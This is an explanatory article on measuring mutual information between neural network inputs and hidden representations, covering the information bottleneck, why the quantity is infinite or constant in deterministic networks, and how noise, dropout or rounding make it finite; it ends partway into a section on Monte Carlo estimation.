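# Mutual information between a neural network's inputs and its hidden representations

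## What is the mutual information between an input and a hidden layer?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. It does this in steps called layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the list of numbers a hidden layer produces is its hidden representation of the input. The layers usually discard some detail about the input. For example, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs doesn't need to keep the colour of a sofa in the photograph.

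Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers use the mutual information between a network's input X and a hidden layer's output Z, written I(X;Z), to measure how much information about the input the layer retains. A value of zero means that the layer's output gives no information about which input the network received. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the maximum value is the total uncertainty about the input before the output is known, and a layer reaches it when its output identifies every input exactly.

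### A layer's output as a random vector

In a plain feedforward network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every number in the result:

Zₗ = σ(Wₗ Zₗ₋₁ + bₗ), with Z₀ = X.

Each entry of the vector Zₗ is the output of one neuron. A common choice for σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which maps any number u to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and constants, but one holds them fixed to measure I(X;Z), so the value describes the network at a single moment in training.

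Nothing is random until we choose the input at random, for example by drawing one photograph from a set, each with equal probability. X is then a random variable, and so is Z, because the network computes Z from X. I(X;Z) therefore depends on both the weights and the distribution of inputs.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, distinguishes deterministic networks from stochastic ones. A deterministic network computes a function, Z = f(X), so it gives the same hidden vector Z every time it receives the same input X. In a stochastic network, the input determines only a probability distribution over hidden vectors, for instance because the network adds random noise to each neuron.

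The variable Z is the whole layer, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) emphasize in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Adding up the information in individual neurons can give the wrong total. For example, suppose two input features, A and B, are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One neuron outputs B, and another outputs 1 when A and B differ and 0 when they agree. Neither neuron alone provides any information about A, but together they determine it.

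### Entropy, bits and nats

Entropy is the uncertainty of a random variable. If Z takes finitely many values z with probabilities p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = Σ p(z) log(1/p(z)).

The entropy is zero when one value is certain. It is largest when all values are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of values. Using a logarithm of base 2 gives the entropy in bits, and using base e gives it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats.

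Entropy in bits can be understood by counting yes/no questions. Suppose Z takes four values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Someone trying to identify the value can ask first about the most likely one, then about the next most likely, and then use a third question to separate the last two. One question is enough half the time, two are needed a quarter of the time, and three are needed otherwise. The average is 1.75 questions, which equals the entropy of Z in bits. For any Z, the best strategy takes an average of at least H(Z) questions and at most H(Z) + 1.

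The conditional entropy H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Learning a particular value of X can increase the uncertainty about Z, but the average never exceeds the original entropy H(Z). For example, if a neuron outputs 1 when at least one of two fair coins shows heads, and 0 otherwise, its output is 1 with probability 3/4 and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the first coin shows tails, the output depends only on the second coin, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If the first coin shows heads, the output must be 1, and the entropy falls to 0. These two cases are equally likely, so the conditional entropy given the first coin is 0.5 bits.

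### Mutual information

The mutual information between input and layer is the difference of those two quantities:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

H(Z) measures the variety in the layer's output, and H(Z|X) measures the part that the input does not account for, such as noise. In a deterministic network, the input fully determines the layer's output, so H(Z|X) is zero and, as Geiger notes, I(X;Z) equals the layer's entropy, H(Z).

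The definition has an equivalent form that treats the two variables alike:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ].

The fraction compares how often x and z occur together with how often they would if X and Z were independent. The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Z are independent. It is symmetric in X and Z, so it can also be written as I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z). This form is closest to the everyday sense of "retains" because it measures how much seeing the layer's output reduces uncertainty about the input.

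A value of 3 bits means that the layer's output removes as much uncertainty about the input as the answers to three yes/no questions, each equally likely to be answered yes or no. If the input was one of a thousand equally likely photographs, and every output narrowed the field equally, 125 candidates would remain. Real layers narrow the field less evenly. The 3 bits are an average, so some outputs may leave only a few candidates while others leave many. The value also doesn't specify which information about the input the output contains.

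Neurons usually output real numbers, and for those an integral replaces the sum. The differential entropy of a variable with probability density p is h(Z) = ∫ p(z) log(1/p(z)) dz, and the mutual information becomes

I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X),

provided both terms are finite. Differential entropy does not count questions. A number spread evenly over an interval of length 1/2 has a differential entropy of −1 bit, and doubling the number raises this to zero although nobody has learned anything. In the difference, such changes of scale cancel.

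Suppose an input X determines a neuron's value, which has a Gaussian distribution with variance s² across inputs, and the network adds independent Gaussian noise with variance n² to produce the output Z. If X affects Z only through the neuron's value before the noise, then I(X;Z) = ½ log(1 + s²/n²), as given in the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*. When s² is 63 times n², the neuron carries ½ log₂ 64 = 3 bits of information about the input. The mutual information grows without limit as the noise variance approaches zero.

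### Eight inputs and three layers

A deterministic network with eight equally likely inputs illustrates how mutual information can change from layer to layer. The input entropy is H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The inputs are numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and the class label Y is the first digit, so there are two classes of four inputs each.

Layer 1 gives each input its own vector. The eight vectors each have probability 1/8, so their entropy is 8 × 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the layer retains all the information about the input. Layer 2 gives the same vector to any two inputs that differ only in the last digit. That leaves four vectors with probability 1/4 each, or 2 bits. The output of layer 2 determines the first two digits but not the third, so 1 bit of uncertainty about the input remains. Layer 3 gives the same vector to all four inputs that share a first digit, so it retains 1 bit of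 information about the input.

| Layer | Inputs that share an output vector | I(X;Z) | Uncertainty left, H(X\|Z) | I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | four pairs | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | two groups of four | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

The last column gives the information about the label. It stays at 1 bit because every layer keeps the first digit, and a choice between two equally likely classes requires only 1 bit.

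The number of distinct vectors determines only the maximum mutual information. If layer 3 gave one vector to input 000 and a second vector to the other seven inputs, it would still have two possible outputs, but I(X;Z₃) would be about 0.54 bits, because seven times out of eight the output would rule out only one input.

Noise lowers the mutual information in a different way, by raising H(Z|X). Suppose that layer 3 still groups the inputs by their first digit, but produces the wrong one of its two vectors one time in ten. The two vectors are still equally common, so H(Z₃) is still 1 bit. But the input no longer fully determines the output, so H(Z₃|X) rises from zero to 0.47 bits, and I(X;Z₃) falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

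### The data processing inequality

In the example, I(X;Z) falls from 3 bits to 2 and then to 1. It could have stayed the same at either step, but it could not have risen, because processing a variable cannot increase the information it carries about its source. This theorem is called the data processing inequality.

The theorem applies when the variables form a Markov chain, X → Z₁ → Z₂, meaning that Z₂ is independent of X once Z₁ is known. A feedforward network satisfies this condition because layer 2 receives only the output of layer 1. The condition still holds if layer 2 adds noise, as long as the noise is independent of X and Z₁.

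The proof needs the chain rule, which splits the information that two layers jointly carry about X into what one layer carries and what the other adds:

I(X;Z₁,Z₂) = I(X;Z₁) + I(X;Z₂|Z₁).

The last term is a conditional mutual information, H(X|Z₁) − H(X|Z₁,Z₂), the further drop in uncertainty about X when someone who already knows Z₁ learns Z₂ as well. Writing out the entropies confirms the rule, since H(X|Z₁) appears once with each sign and cancels. The argument in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes is to apply the rule in both orders and equate the results:

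I(X;Z₁) + I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = I(X;Z₂) + I(X;Z₁|Z₂).

By the Markov condition, Z₂ adds nothing to Z₁, so I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = 0. What remains is

I(X;Z₁) = I(X;Z₂) + I(X;Z₁|Z₂) ≥ I(X;Z₂),

because a conditional mutual information is never negative. The term I(X;Z₁|Z₂) is the exact loss between the layers. In the eight-input network it is the third binary digit, and the equation reads 3 = 2 + 1. The two layers carry equal information only when Z₁ has nothing to add for someone who already knows Z₂.

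Repeating the step through a network with m hidden layers gives

H(X) ≥ I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Zₘ).

Geiger points out that the ordering holds for both deterministic and stochastic networks, but only for the true mutual information, and that estimates of it can rise with depth.

Residual connections carry a layer's output past later layers and add it back in further on. Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, argues that this breaks the Markov chain. This is right for a bypassed layer, since information can travel around it. The inequality still holds between points where Z includes everything that the network passes forward, including the values that bypass layers.

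### Invariance under invertible maps

A map is invertible if its input can be worked out exactly from its output. Applying invertible maps φ and ψ to X and Z does not change their mutual information, so I(X;Z) = I(φ(X);ψ(Z)). This follows from the data processing inequality. Computing ψ(Z) from Z cannot increase the information about X, and neither can recovering Z from ψ(Z), so Z and ψ(Z) must carry the same amount of information about X.

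The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, and two training runs may spread the same content over the neurons in different ways. A measure that depended on these details would make layers hard to compare. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose mutual information largely because it is the same for two layers that differ by an invertible map, even if their individual neurons respond to entirely different features.

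Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also acknowledged that the invariance has a serious drawback. In the eight-input network, I(X;Z₁) remains 3 bits and I(Z₁;Y) remains 1 bit however the eight vectors of layer 1 are shuffled among the inputs. Yet a single neuron might have been able to pick out the first digit before the shuffle, and doing so afterwards may take a much more complicated function. To bring some of the geometry of the problem back into the mutual information, they softened the rule that assigns labels, so that the probability of a label varies with the input's distance from the boundary between classes. This requires an extra assumption about the labels.

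### Information about the input and information about the label

I(X;Z) counts every distinction between inputs that survives in the layer, whether or not it has any use. I(Z;Y) counts only what the layer reveals about the label. The network receives the label's information solely by way of the input, so the variables form a longer chain, Y → X → Z₁ → Z₂, and the data processing inequality applies again:

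I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y).

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) state in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* that later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier layer has lost. The same chain also implies I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so a layer cannot contain more information about the label than about the input.

I(X;Z) can be positive even when I(Z;Y) is zero. Suppose that layer 3 of the example grouped the inputs by their middle digit. I(X;Z₃) would still be 1 bit, but each group would hold two inputs from each class, so I(Z₃;Y) would be zero and no later layer could predict the class better than chance. The value of I(X;Z) alone therefore does not show whether a layer has kept the information needed for the task.

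High accuracy requires a high I(Z;Y) in every layer. Geiger explains that this is not enough to guarantee high accuracy, because the rest of the network may be unable to extract the information in a layer.

### The information bottleneck

A good layer for a classifier might keep everything about the label and as little else as possible. The information bottleneck, introduced by Naftali Tishby and colleagues in 1999, expresses this idea as an optimisation problem. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) define the problem as finding a way to compute Z from X, possibly with randomness, that minimises I(X;Z) while keeping I(Z;Y) at or above a threshold α. They trace the problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it for a different purpose.

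In practice researchers usually minimise a single expression,

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where the number β sets the worth of a bit about the label relative to a bit about the input. In the eight-input network with β = 2, layer 1 scores 3 − 2 = 1, layer 2 scores 0 and layer 3 scores −1, the lowest score possible. With β = ½, layer 3 scores ½, and a layer that ignores its input and always outputs the same vector beats it with a score of zero. At that price the label is not worth remembering.

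Tishby and Zaslavsky brought the idea into the study of deep networks in 2015. They described each layer by how much information it retains about the input and the label, and proposed that each layer should maximise I(Zₗ;Y) while minimising I(Zₗ₋₁;Zₗ), the information it shares with the previous layer. They argued that discarding information would help a network generalise, meaning perform well on inputs outside its training data. If a representation takes K distinct values, the information about the label estimated from n training examples can exceed the true amount by order K/√n, for a fixed number of classes. Tishby and Zaslavsky took the effective number of values to be about 2 to the power I(X;Z), with I(X;Z) in bits. Each additional bit about the input then doubles the possible error, and offsetting that takes four times as many examples.

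They concluded from this that compression is necessary for generalisation, but the bound does not show that. It limits only the worst-case error, and a layer with a large I(X;Z) may do far better. The 2015 paper also contained no measurements, only a sketch of the path that the layers of a typical network might follow.

Two years later, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured mutual information in small networks trained on an artificial task with 4,096 equally likely inputs, which makes H(X) 12 bits. The inputs fell into 64 groups, and the group alone determined the probability of each label, so at most 6 of the 12 bits could matter to the task. The label carried about 0.99 bits of information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point in what they called the information plane, with I(X;Z) on one axis and I(Z;Y) on the other, and followed the points through training.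 From these plots they concluded that learning has two phases. This led to a long dispute, and according to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, much of it was about whether I(X;Z) can change at all in a deterministic network.

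## Why is it infinite or constant in an ordinary network, and how is it made finite?

Most trained networks are deterministic when in use. For such a network, I(X;Z) is usually infinite if the inputs vary continuously, or the logarithm of the number of inputs if they come from a finite dataset. Neither value depends on the weights, so neither changes during training. To get a value that does depend on the weights, researchers round the layer's output or add noise, and each way of doing this defines a different quantity.

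### Reading a number digit by digit

Suppose the input is a single number x, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a one-neuron layer passes it on unchanged. The first binary digit of the output shows whether x lies in the lower or upper half of the interval, which is 1 bit of information. The second digit narrows x down to a quarter of the interval and gives another bit. The digits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so k digits give k bits. The exact output has infinitely many digits, so I(X;Z) is infinite.

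Shrinking the output leaves the mutual information infinite. If the layer divides x by 1,000, multiplying the output by 1,000 recovers every digit. The formula for a neuron with Gaussian noise, ½ log(1 + s²/n²), also goes to infinity as the noise variance n² goes to zero, however small the signal variance s² is. In terms of differential entropy, h(Z) is finite, but h(Z|X) is minus infinity because Z has no spread once X is known.

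### Continuous inputs

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved that the same thing happens in almost every deterministic network for certain common choices of the nonlinear function σ, called the activation function. Their theorem has two conditions:

- At least part of the input's distribution has a probability density, and this density is continuous on some closed and bounded region.
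- The activation function either has a continuous slope that is always positive, or is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes the distance between any two numbers by at most a fixed factor in either direction.

Under these conditions, I(X;Zₗ) = ∞ for every hidden layer and almost every choice of weights. The exceptions, such as setting all the weights to exactly zero, have zero probability if the weights are random real numbers. The slope condition holds for the sigmoid and for tanh, a similar S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 1 for positive numbers and a small positive slope for negative ones, is bi-Lipschitz. The theorem does not cover step functions or the ordinary ReLU, max(0, u), because both have flat parts.

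Even a layer with a single neuron that receives a weighted sum of 784 pixel values has infinite mutual information with the image, although no one could reconstruct the image from that sum. The sum specifies one number to infinite precision but leaves the other 783 dimensions of the image undetermined. The data processing inequality still holds, but it can't be used to rank the layers because the mutual information is infinite at each one.

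Amjad and Geiger therefore advise against estimating I(X;Z) from samples in this setting. Estimators of mutual information are valid only if the true value is finite. Amjad and Geiger argue that when it is infinite, a finite estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the mutual information.

Digital images are discrete. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels per pixel has an entropy of at most 6,272 bits, so no layer can carry more information than that about the image. Geiger still considers a continuous distribution an appropriate model for such a large set of possible images. Treating the inputs as discrete makes the mutual information finite but leads to a different problem.

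### A finite dataset

Many studies treat the N inputs in a dataset as the only possible inputs, each with probability 1/N, so the input entropy is log N. If the activation function is strictly increasing, two different inputs x and x′ produce the same value in a first-layer neuron only if the neuron's weights w satisfy w·(x − x′) = 0. Random real weights satisfy this equation with probability zero. The same reasoning extends to later layers and to all pairs of inputs, because there are finitely many pairs. For almost all weights, every input therefore has a different hidden vector, and I(X;Z) = log N at every layer throughout training.

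In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task with 4,096 inputs, even a layer of three neurons therefore carries the full 12 bits (about 8.3 nats). Doubling the number of distinct inputs would add 1 bit at every layer, regardless of what the network had learned. But their plots showed I(X;Z) rising and falling during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2019) concluded that these changes must have been estimation errors, because the true value could not have changed.

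The constant value is also a problem when training a network by minimising I(X;Z), as in the information bottleneck. Amjad and Geiger point out that the value changes only when two inputs merge into one hidden vector or separate again. Between such events its gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so gradient-based training cannot use it to update them. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cover the infinite and constant cases alongside the information plane.

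### When a deterministic network does lose information

A deterministic layer loses information only by giving different inputs the same output. A ReLU does this to negative numbers, since it outputs zero for all of them. Suppose that half of the 4,096 inputs make every neuron in a ReLU layer output zero, while the other half keep distinct vectors. The all-zero vector has probability 1/2 and contributes 0.5 bits to the entropy. The other 2,048 vectors contribute 6 bits, so I(X;Z) is 6.5 bits instead of 12. With continuous inputs, I(X;Z) can still be infinite after the same loss, because the inputs that keep distinct outputs can still carry infinitely many digits.

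Amjad and Geiger give an example in which the mutual information I(X;Z) can jump between finite and infinite. They combine two ReLU neurons so that the output is 0 for inputs below a, rises steadily between a and a + b, and stays at b for larger inputs. The inputs come from several separate intervals. If the rising part lies in a gap between these intervals, the output takes at most two values, so I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit. If a small change in a moves the rising part onto inputs that occur, I(X;Z) becomes infinite.

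In the extreme case, a ReLU layer outputs zero for every input, so I(X;Z) is zero. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, found such "dead" layers in rare training runs and repeated those runs. Step-function neurons also lose information. If each of d neurons can output only 0 or 1, the layer has at most 2ᵈ possible outputs, so I(X;Z) is at most d bits.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, which limits how many values a neuron can take. A 32-bit number has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. That is still more than enough for a single neuron to give each input in a typical dataset its own value. Lorenzen and colleagues calculated the mutual information exactly in 32-bit networks trained on the task with 4,096 inputs and found that almost no information was lost between layers.

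### Binning and measurement noise

Binning divides the range of each neuron's output into intervals and replaces the output with the number of the interval it falls in. The mutual information is then I(X;Bin(Z)), which for a deterministic network equals the entropy H(Bin(Z)). With d neurons and m intervals per neuron, this entropy can't exceed d log m. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 intervals between −1 and 1, which allows up to 14.7 bits in a layer of three neurons, whereas two intervals per neuron would have allowed only 3 bits.

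Geiger illustrates the effect of bin width with 512 inputs from four equally common classes in a layer of two neurons. Suppose that each class forms its own cluster. The same network can then give different values for the binned mutual information, depending on the bin width. The value is 2 bits if each cluster fits into one bin and no two clusters share a bin, 9 bits if the bins are so narrow that every input has its own, and zero if one bin covers everything.

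In wide layers, even very coarse binning may remove almost no information. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two intervals per neuron in a network that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across each image. For 10,000 images, the binned entropy stayed close to its maximum of 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of intervals, so images rarely share one.

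The other common approach adds Gaussian noise E to a copy of the layer's output and computes I(X;Z+E). In a deterministic network, someone who knows the input is uncertain only about the noise, so h(Z+E|X) equals h(E), and

I(X;Z+E) = h(Z+E) − h(E).

The term h(E) is a known constant, so the mutual information depends on the network only through h(Z+E). For a finite dataset, the density of Z+E is a Gaussian mixture, with one bell curve centred on each input's hidden vector. The mutual information is zero if all the hidden vectors coincide, and close to log N if they are far apart compared with the width of the noise. Geiger notes that the noise width plays a role similar to that of the bin width. Unlike the binned quantity, the noisy one can change smoothly with the weights, so gradient-based training can minimise it.

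Researchers apply binning and measurement noise outside the network. Later layers still receive the exact values, so they can use distinctions that are lost in the measurement. The true I(X;Z) remains infinite or constant, and only the information available at the researcher's chosen resolution changes over training.

### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the noise part of the network:

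Zₗ = fₗ(Zₗ₋₁) + Eₗ,

where fₗ is the layer's ordinary function and Eₗ is fresh Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation n for every neuron. Each hidden layer receives the noisy output of the one before, and only the final output has no noise added. I(X;Zₗ) is then a finite property of the network itself, and the data processing inequality applies to it. They chose noise of equal strength in all directions so that the result would be comparable to binning, which treats all neurons alike.

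Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, explain why the value is finite. Communication through a channel with Gaussian noise has a limited capacity as long as the signal has finite variance. For a layer of d neurons whose values before the noise have variances s₁², …, s_d², the limit is

I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log(1 + s₁²/n²) + … + ½ log(1 + s_d²/n²).

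A tanh neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, so its variance is at most 1. With a noise level of 0.1, it can carry at most 3.3 bits. A layer of three such neurons can carry at most 10 bits, too few to identify 4,096 equally likely inputs.

In the first hidden layer, injected noise gives the same formula as measurement noise. In deeper layers, noise from earlier layers has passed through nonlinear functions, so the uncertainty h(Z|X) usually has no simple formula, and researchers estimate it by sampling.

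The amount of noise can also depend on the input. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (Adilova, Petzka et al., 2026) studies the conditional entropy bottleneck, a training method in which the network learns a hidden vector and a noise variance for each input. Training penalises I(X;Z|Y), the information the layer carries about the input beyond what it reveals about the label, which favours more noise, and classification errors, which favours less. The variance settles above zero, so I(X;Z|Y) is finite.

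### Dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that already makes networks random. In its usual form, it switches off each neuron with some probability by multiplying its output by 0 or 1. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer proved that this form of dropout doesn't make I(X;Z) finite if the network satisfies the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem.

Let B be the random pattern of neurons that are on and off. B is independent of the input, and its entropy is at most 1 bit per neuron. The chain rule gives

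I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Z|B) − H(B).

The term I(X;Z|B) is an average over all patterns. In one of them every neuron is on, and the layer carries infinite information, as it would without dropout. If a layer has 100 neurons and each stays on with probability 0.8, this pattern occurs only about twice in ten billion trials, but the average is still infinite, even after subtracting a finite H(B).

A second theorem covers any other way of choosing the on/off patterns, including ones that never leave every neuron on. In all these cases, I(X;Z) is either infinite or zero, and it is zero only if the patterns almost surely block all information from reaching the layer. When I(X;Z) is infinite, the paper calls any finite estimate of it "infinitely wrong".

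Dropout with continuous noise behaves differently. It multiplies each neuron's output fᵢ(X) by a random number Dᵢ from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean 1. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer proved that I(X;Z) is finite under the following conditions:

- The inputs are bounded, and the activation functions are Lipschitz, so their slopes never exceed a fixed limit.
- Once the input is known, the random factors Dᵢ are independent of one another, with bounded differential entropy and a bounded average square.
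- The average of log |fᵢ(X)|, taken over inputs for which fᵢ(X) is not zero, is finite for every neuron.

The last condition is needed because the noise is proportional to the neuron's output. When the output is close to zero, so is the noise, and the output can reveal its exact value to many digits. For nonzero outputs, the conditional entropy is

h(Zᵢ|X) = E[h(Dᵢ|X)] + E[log |fᵢ(X)|],

where E[·] is the average over inputs. If outputs very close to zero were too common, the second term could be minus infinity. Outputs of exactly zero cause no such problem, since whether a neuron's output is zero is a yes/no question and carries at most 1 bit.

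The last condition can fail, but the paper's example of this is deliberately unrealistic. It uses the input X = e^(−X′), where X′ is a random variable with an infinite mean, so X is extremely close to zero too often for the condition to hold. The paper also proves that ReLU networks satisfy the condition whenever the input has a bounded density on a bounded region.

In 2026, Adilova and colleagues extended the result to analytic activation functions, which are very smooth functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and GELU. The zeros of an analytic function that isn't zero everywhere form a set of lower dimension than the input space. Near that set, the function's size is at least a constant times some power of the distance to it, so its logarithm falls slowly enough for the average to remain finite. The data processing inequality then implies that every layer that receives its input only through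 a continuous dropout layer also has finite mutual information with the network's input.

Dropout is normally switched off after training, which makes the network deterministic again. Adilova and colleagues kept dropout on when they measured mutual information in 2026, so their values describe the network in its training mode.

### Rounding inside the network

Rounding can also be part of the network. Throughout training, Lorenzen and colleagues rounded each neuron's output to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced values before passing it to the next layer. A layer of d neurons then has at most 2^(kd) possible outputs and carries at most kd bits. For a finite dataset, one can count how often each output occurs and calculate I(X;Z) exactly. Unlike binning after the fact, this calculation ignores no information available to later layers.

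With k = 8, the networks fitted the task with 4,096 inputs about as well as unrounded ones. With k = 4, the networks lost more information between layers but also fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues took this to suggest that coarse binning leaves out information an ordinary network needs.

An exact calculation can still be uninformative. On MNIST, networks with wide layers kept nearly all the information even at 8 bits, and only the last layer could be distinguished from the rest. To see more differences between layers, Lorenzen and colleagues had to use hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90%, compared with over 95% for wider networks.

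Binary networks are the extreme case of rounding, since each hidden output has only two possible values. Geiger's review describes networks in which every weight and hidden output is +1 or −1, and random binary networks, in which a sigmoid gives the probability that each neuron outputs 1. Researchers calculated the mutual information exactly for random binary layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 neurons. The earlier difficulty returns in larger binary layers, because 20 neurons have about a million possible outputs, far more than the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set.

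### Counting the groups that can be told apart

For networks with additive Gaussian noise, Goldfeld and colleagues interpret I(X;Z) as the information sent over a noisy communication channel. The signal for each input is the layer's output before noise, and the receiver gets the signal plus noise. Inputs whose signals are much closer together than the noise level are practically indistinguishable. I(X;Z) is then roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable groups of inputs. If the groups differ in size, the entropy of group membership is a better approximation.

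Their smallest example is a single tanh neuron with noise level 0.01 and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Training gives the neuron a bias of about −2.3 times its weight w. The table shows the neuron's outputs before noise for three values of w, and the mutual information calculated from the groups those outputs form.

| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Distinguishable groups | I(X;Z) |
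|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37, 0.21 | four single inputs | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | one pair, two single inputs | about 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | one group of three, one single input | about 0.81 bits |

Without noise, all three rows would give 2 bits, because the outputs that look equal in the table still differ in later decimal places. The noise level can also determine whether the value rises or falls. Goldfeld and colleagues found that with much stronger noise, the three lower inputs are indistinguishable at every weight. I(X;Z) then only increases as the fourth input moves away from them.

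Mutual information can therefore be low for two reasons. Adilova and colleagues showed this in 2026 by separately varying the noise and the spread of the hidden vectors in a simulated layer. Mutual information was low when the noise was strong and also when the vectors formed tight clusters, but a direct measure of clustering detected only the clusters.

The value also depends on the scale of the layer's output. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 is added to the number x from the beginning of this section, I(X;Z) is about 4.6 bits, as if the neuron could distinguish 24 equally likely values. If the layer multiplies x by 10 before the same noise is added, I(X;Z) rises to about 7.9 bits, although the multiplication adds no information about x. Bins of fixed width have the same problem. An invertible map applied after the noise still leaves mutual information unchanged, but one applied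 before the noise can change it, even if the map only changes the units in which the layer represents its input.

Geiger quotes a warning from Saxe and colleagues, who used measurement noise in 2018, that different architectures can then "no longer be compared in a common currency of mutual information". Amjad and Geiger recommend adapting the bins or the noise to the layer's own statistics, so that simple rescaling can't change the result. Multiplicative noise adapts to rescaling automatically, because multiplying a layer's output by 10 also multiplies its noise by 10. But adding a large constant to every output can still change the result, because it increases the noise without moving the signals further apart.

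### Do noisy networks resemble ordinary ones?

A finite value for a noisy network helps us understand ordinary networks only if the two kinds of network behave similarly. Goldfeld and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on MNIST. They trained eight networks at each noise level, each from different random starting weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of errors on the validation images across the eight runs.

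| Noise level during training | Validation errors |
|---|---|
| None | 50 ± 4.6 |
| 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |

Noise of up to 0.1 barely changed the error rate, while noise of 0.5 raised it to about 22%. The hidden vectors were also similar to those of the noiseless network when the noise was weak, and became less similar as the noise increased.

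However, Goldfeld and colleagues switched the noise off for these tests. The comparison therefore shows that training with weak noise produces a good deterministic network, but not how many errors the network makes with the noise on, when I(X;Z) is finite. Weaker noise also requires more samples to estimate the mutual information, which is a reason to use more noise than is best for accuracy. They sometimes raised the noise level for this reason.

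Adilova, Geiger and Fischer object that practitioners rarely use networks with additive noise, which limits what such networks can show about ordinary ones. Continuous dropout is closer to common practice, although on/off dropout remains more popular. With Gaussian dropout in one layer, their small convolutional network reached 99% accuracy on MNIST. A larger network, ResNet18, reached 94% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. However, the noise level can't be chosen freely, because Adilova and colleagues found in the 2026 experiments that training was stable only within a narrow range of dropout values.

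## How does Monte Carlo sampling estimate it?

With Gaussian noise in the network, both terms of the mutual information are finite:

I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(Z|X).

Calculating these two differential entropies exactly requires the probability density of Z, which has no usable formula in most real networks. Goldfeld and colleagues approximate the density by a mixture of bell curves, then estimate the mixture's entropy by Monte Carlo sampling, which approximates an integral with an average over random samples. The difference between the two estimated entropies is Î(X;Z), an estimate of I(X;Z).

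### A bell curve on every hidden vector

Write S for the output of a layer of d neurons before it adds its own noise, which has standard deviation n. When S has a known value s, the density of Z is a bell curve centred on s:

φ(z − s) = (2πn²)^(−d/2) exp(−|z − s|² / 2n²),

where |z − s| is the distance between the two vectors. Passing N inputs through the network gives N vectors s₁, …, s_N. The average of the bell curves centred on them is a Gaussian mixture,

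g(z) = (1/N) [φ(z − s₁) + … + φ(z − s_N)],

which approximates the density of Z.

This approximation uses directly recorded values of S and the exact, known shape of the noise, whereas general-purpose entropy estimators use only the noisy outputs. A kernel density estimator, for example, also places a bump on each sample, but the researcher has to choose the width of the bumps. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) compared the mixture with kernel density estimators and with estimators based on the distances between neighbouring samples. In the paper's simulations, the mixture's error shrank faster as the number of samples grew, and the mixture scaled better to higher dimensions.

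The entropy of the mixture is an integral over as many dimensions as the layer has neurons:

h(g) = −∫ g(z) log g(z) dz.

The integral has a simple answer for a single bell curve because the logarithm undoes the exponential. The logarithm of a sum of bell curves does not simplify like this. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, note that the entropy of a mixture usually has no closed-form expression, so it has to be approximated.

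### Averaging over random points

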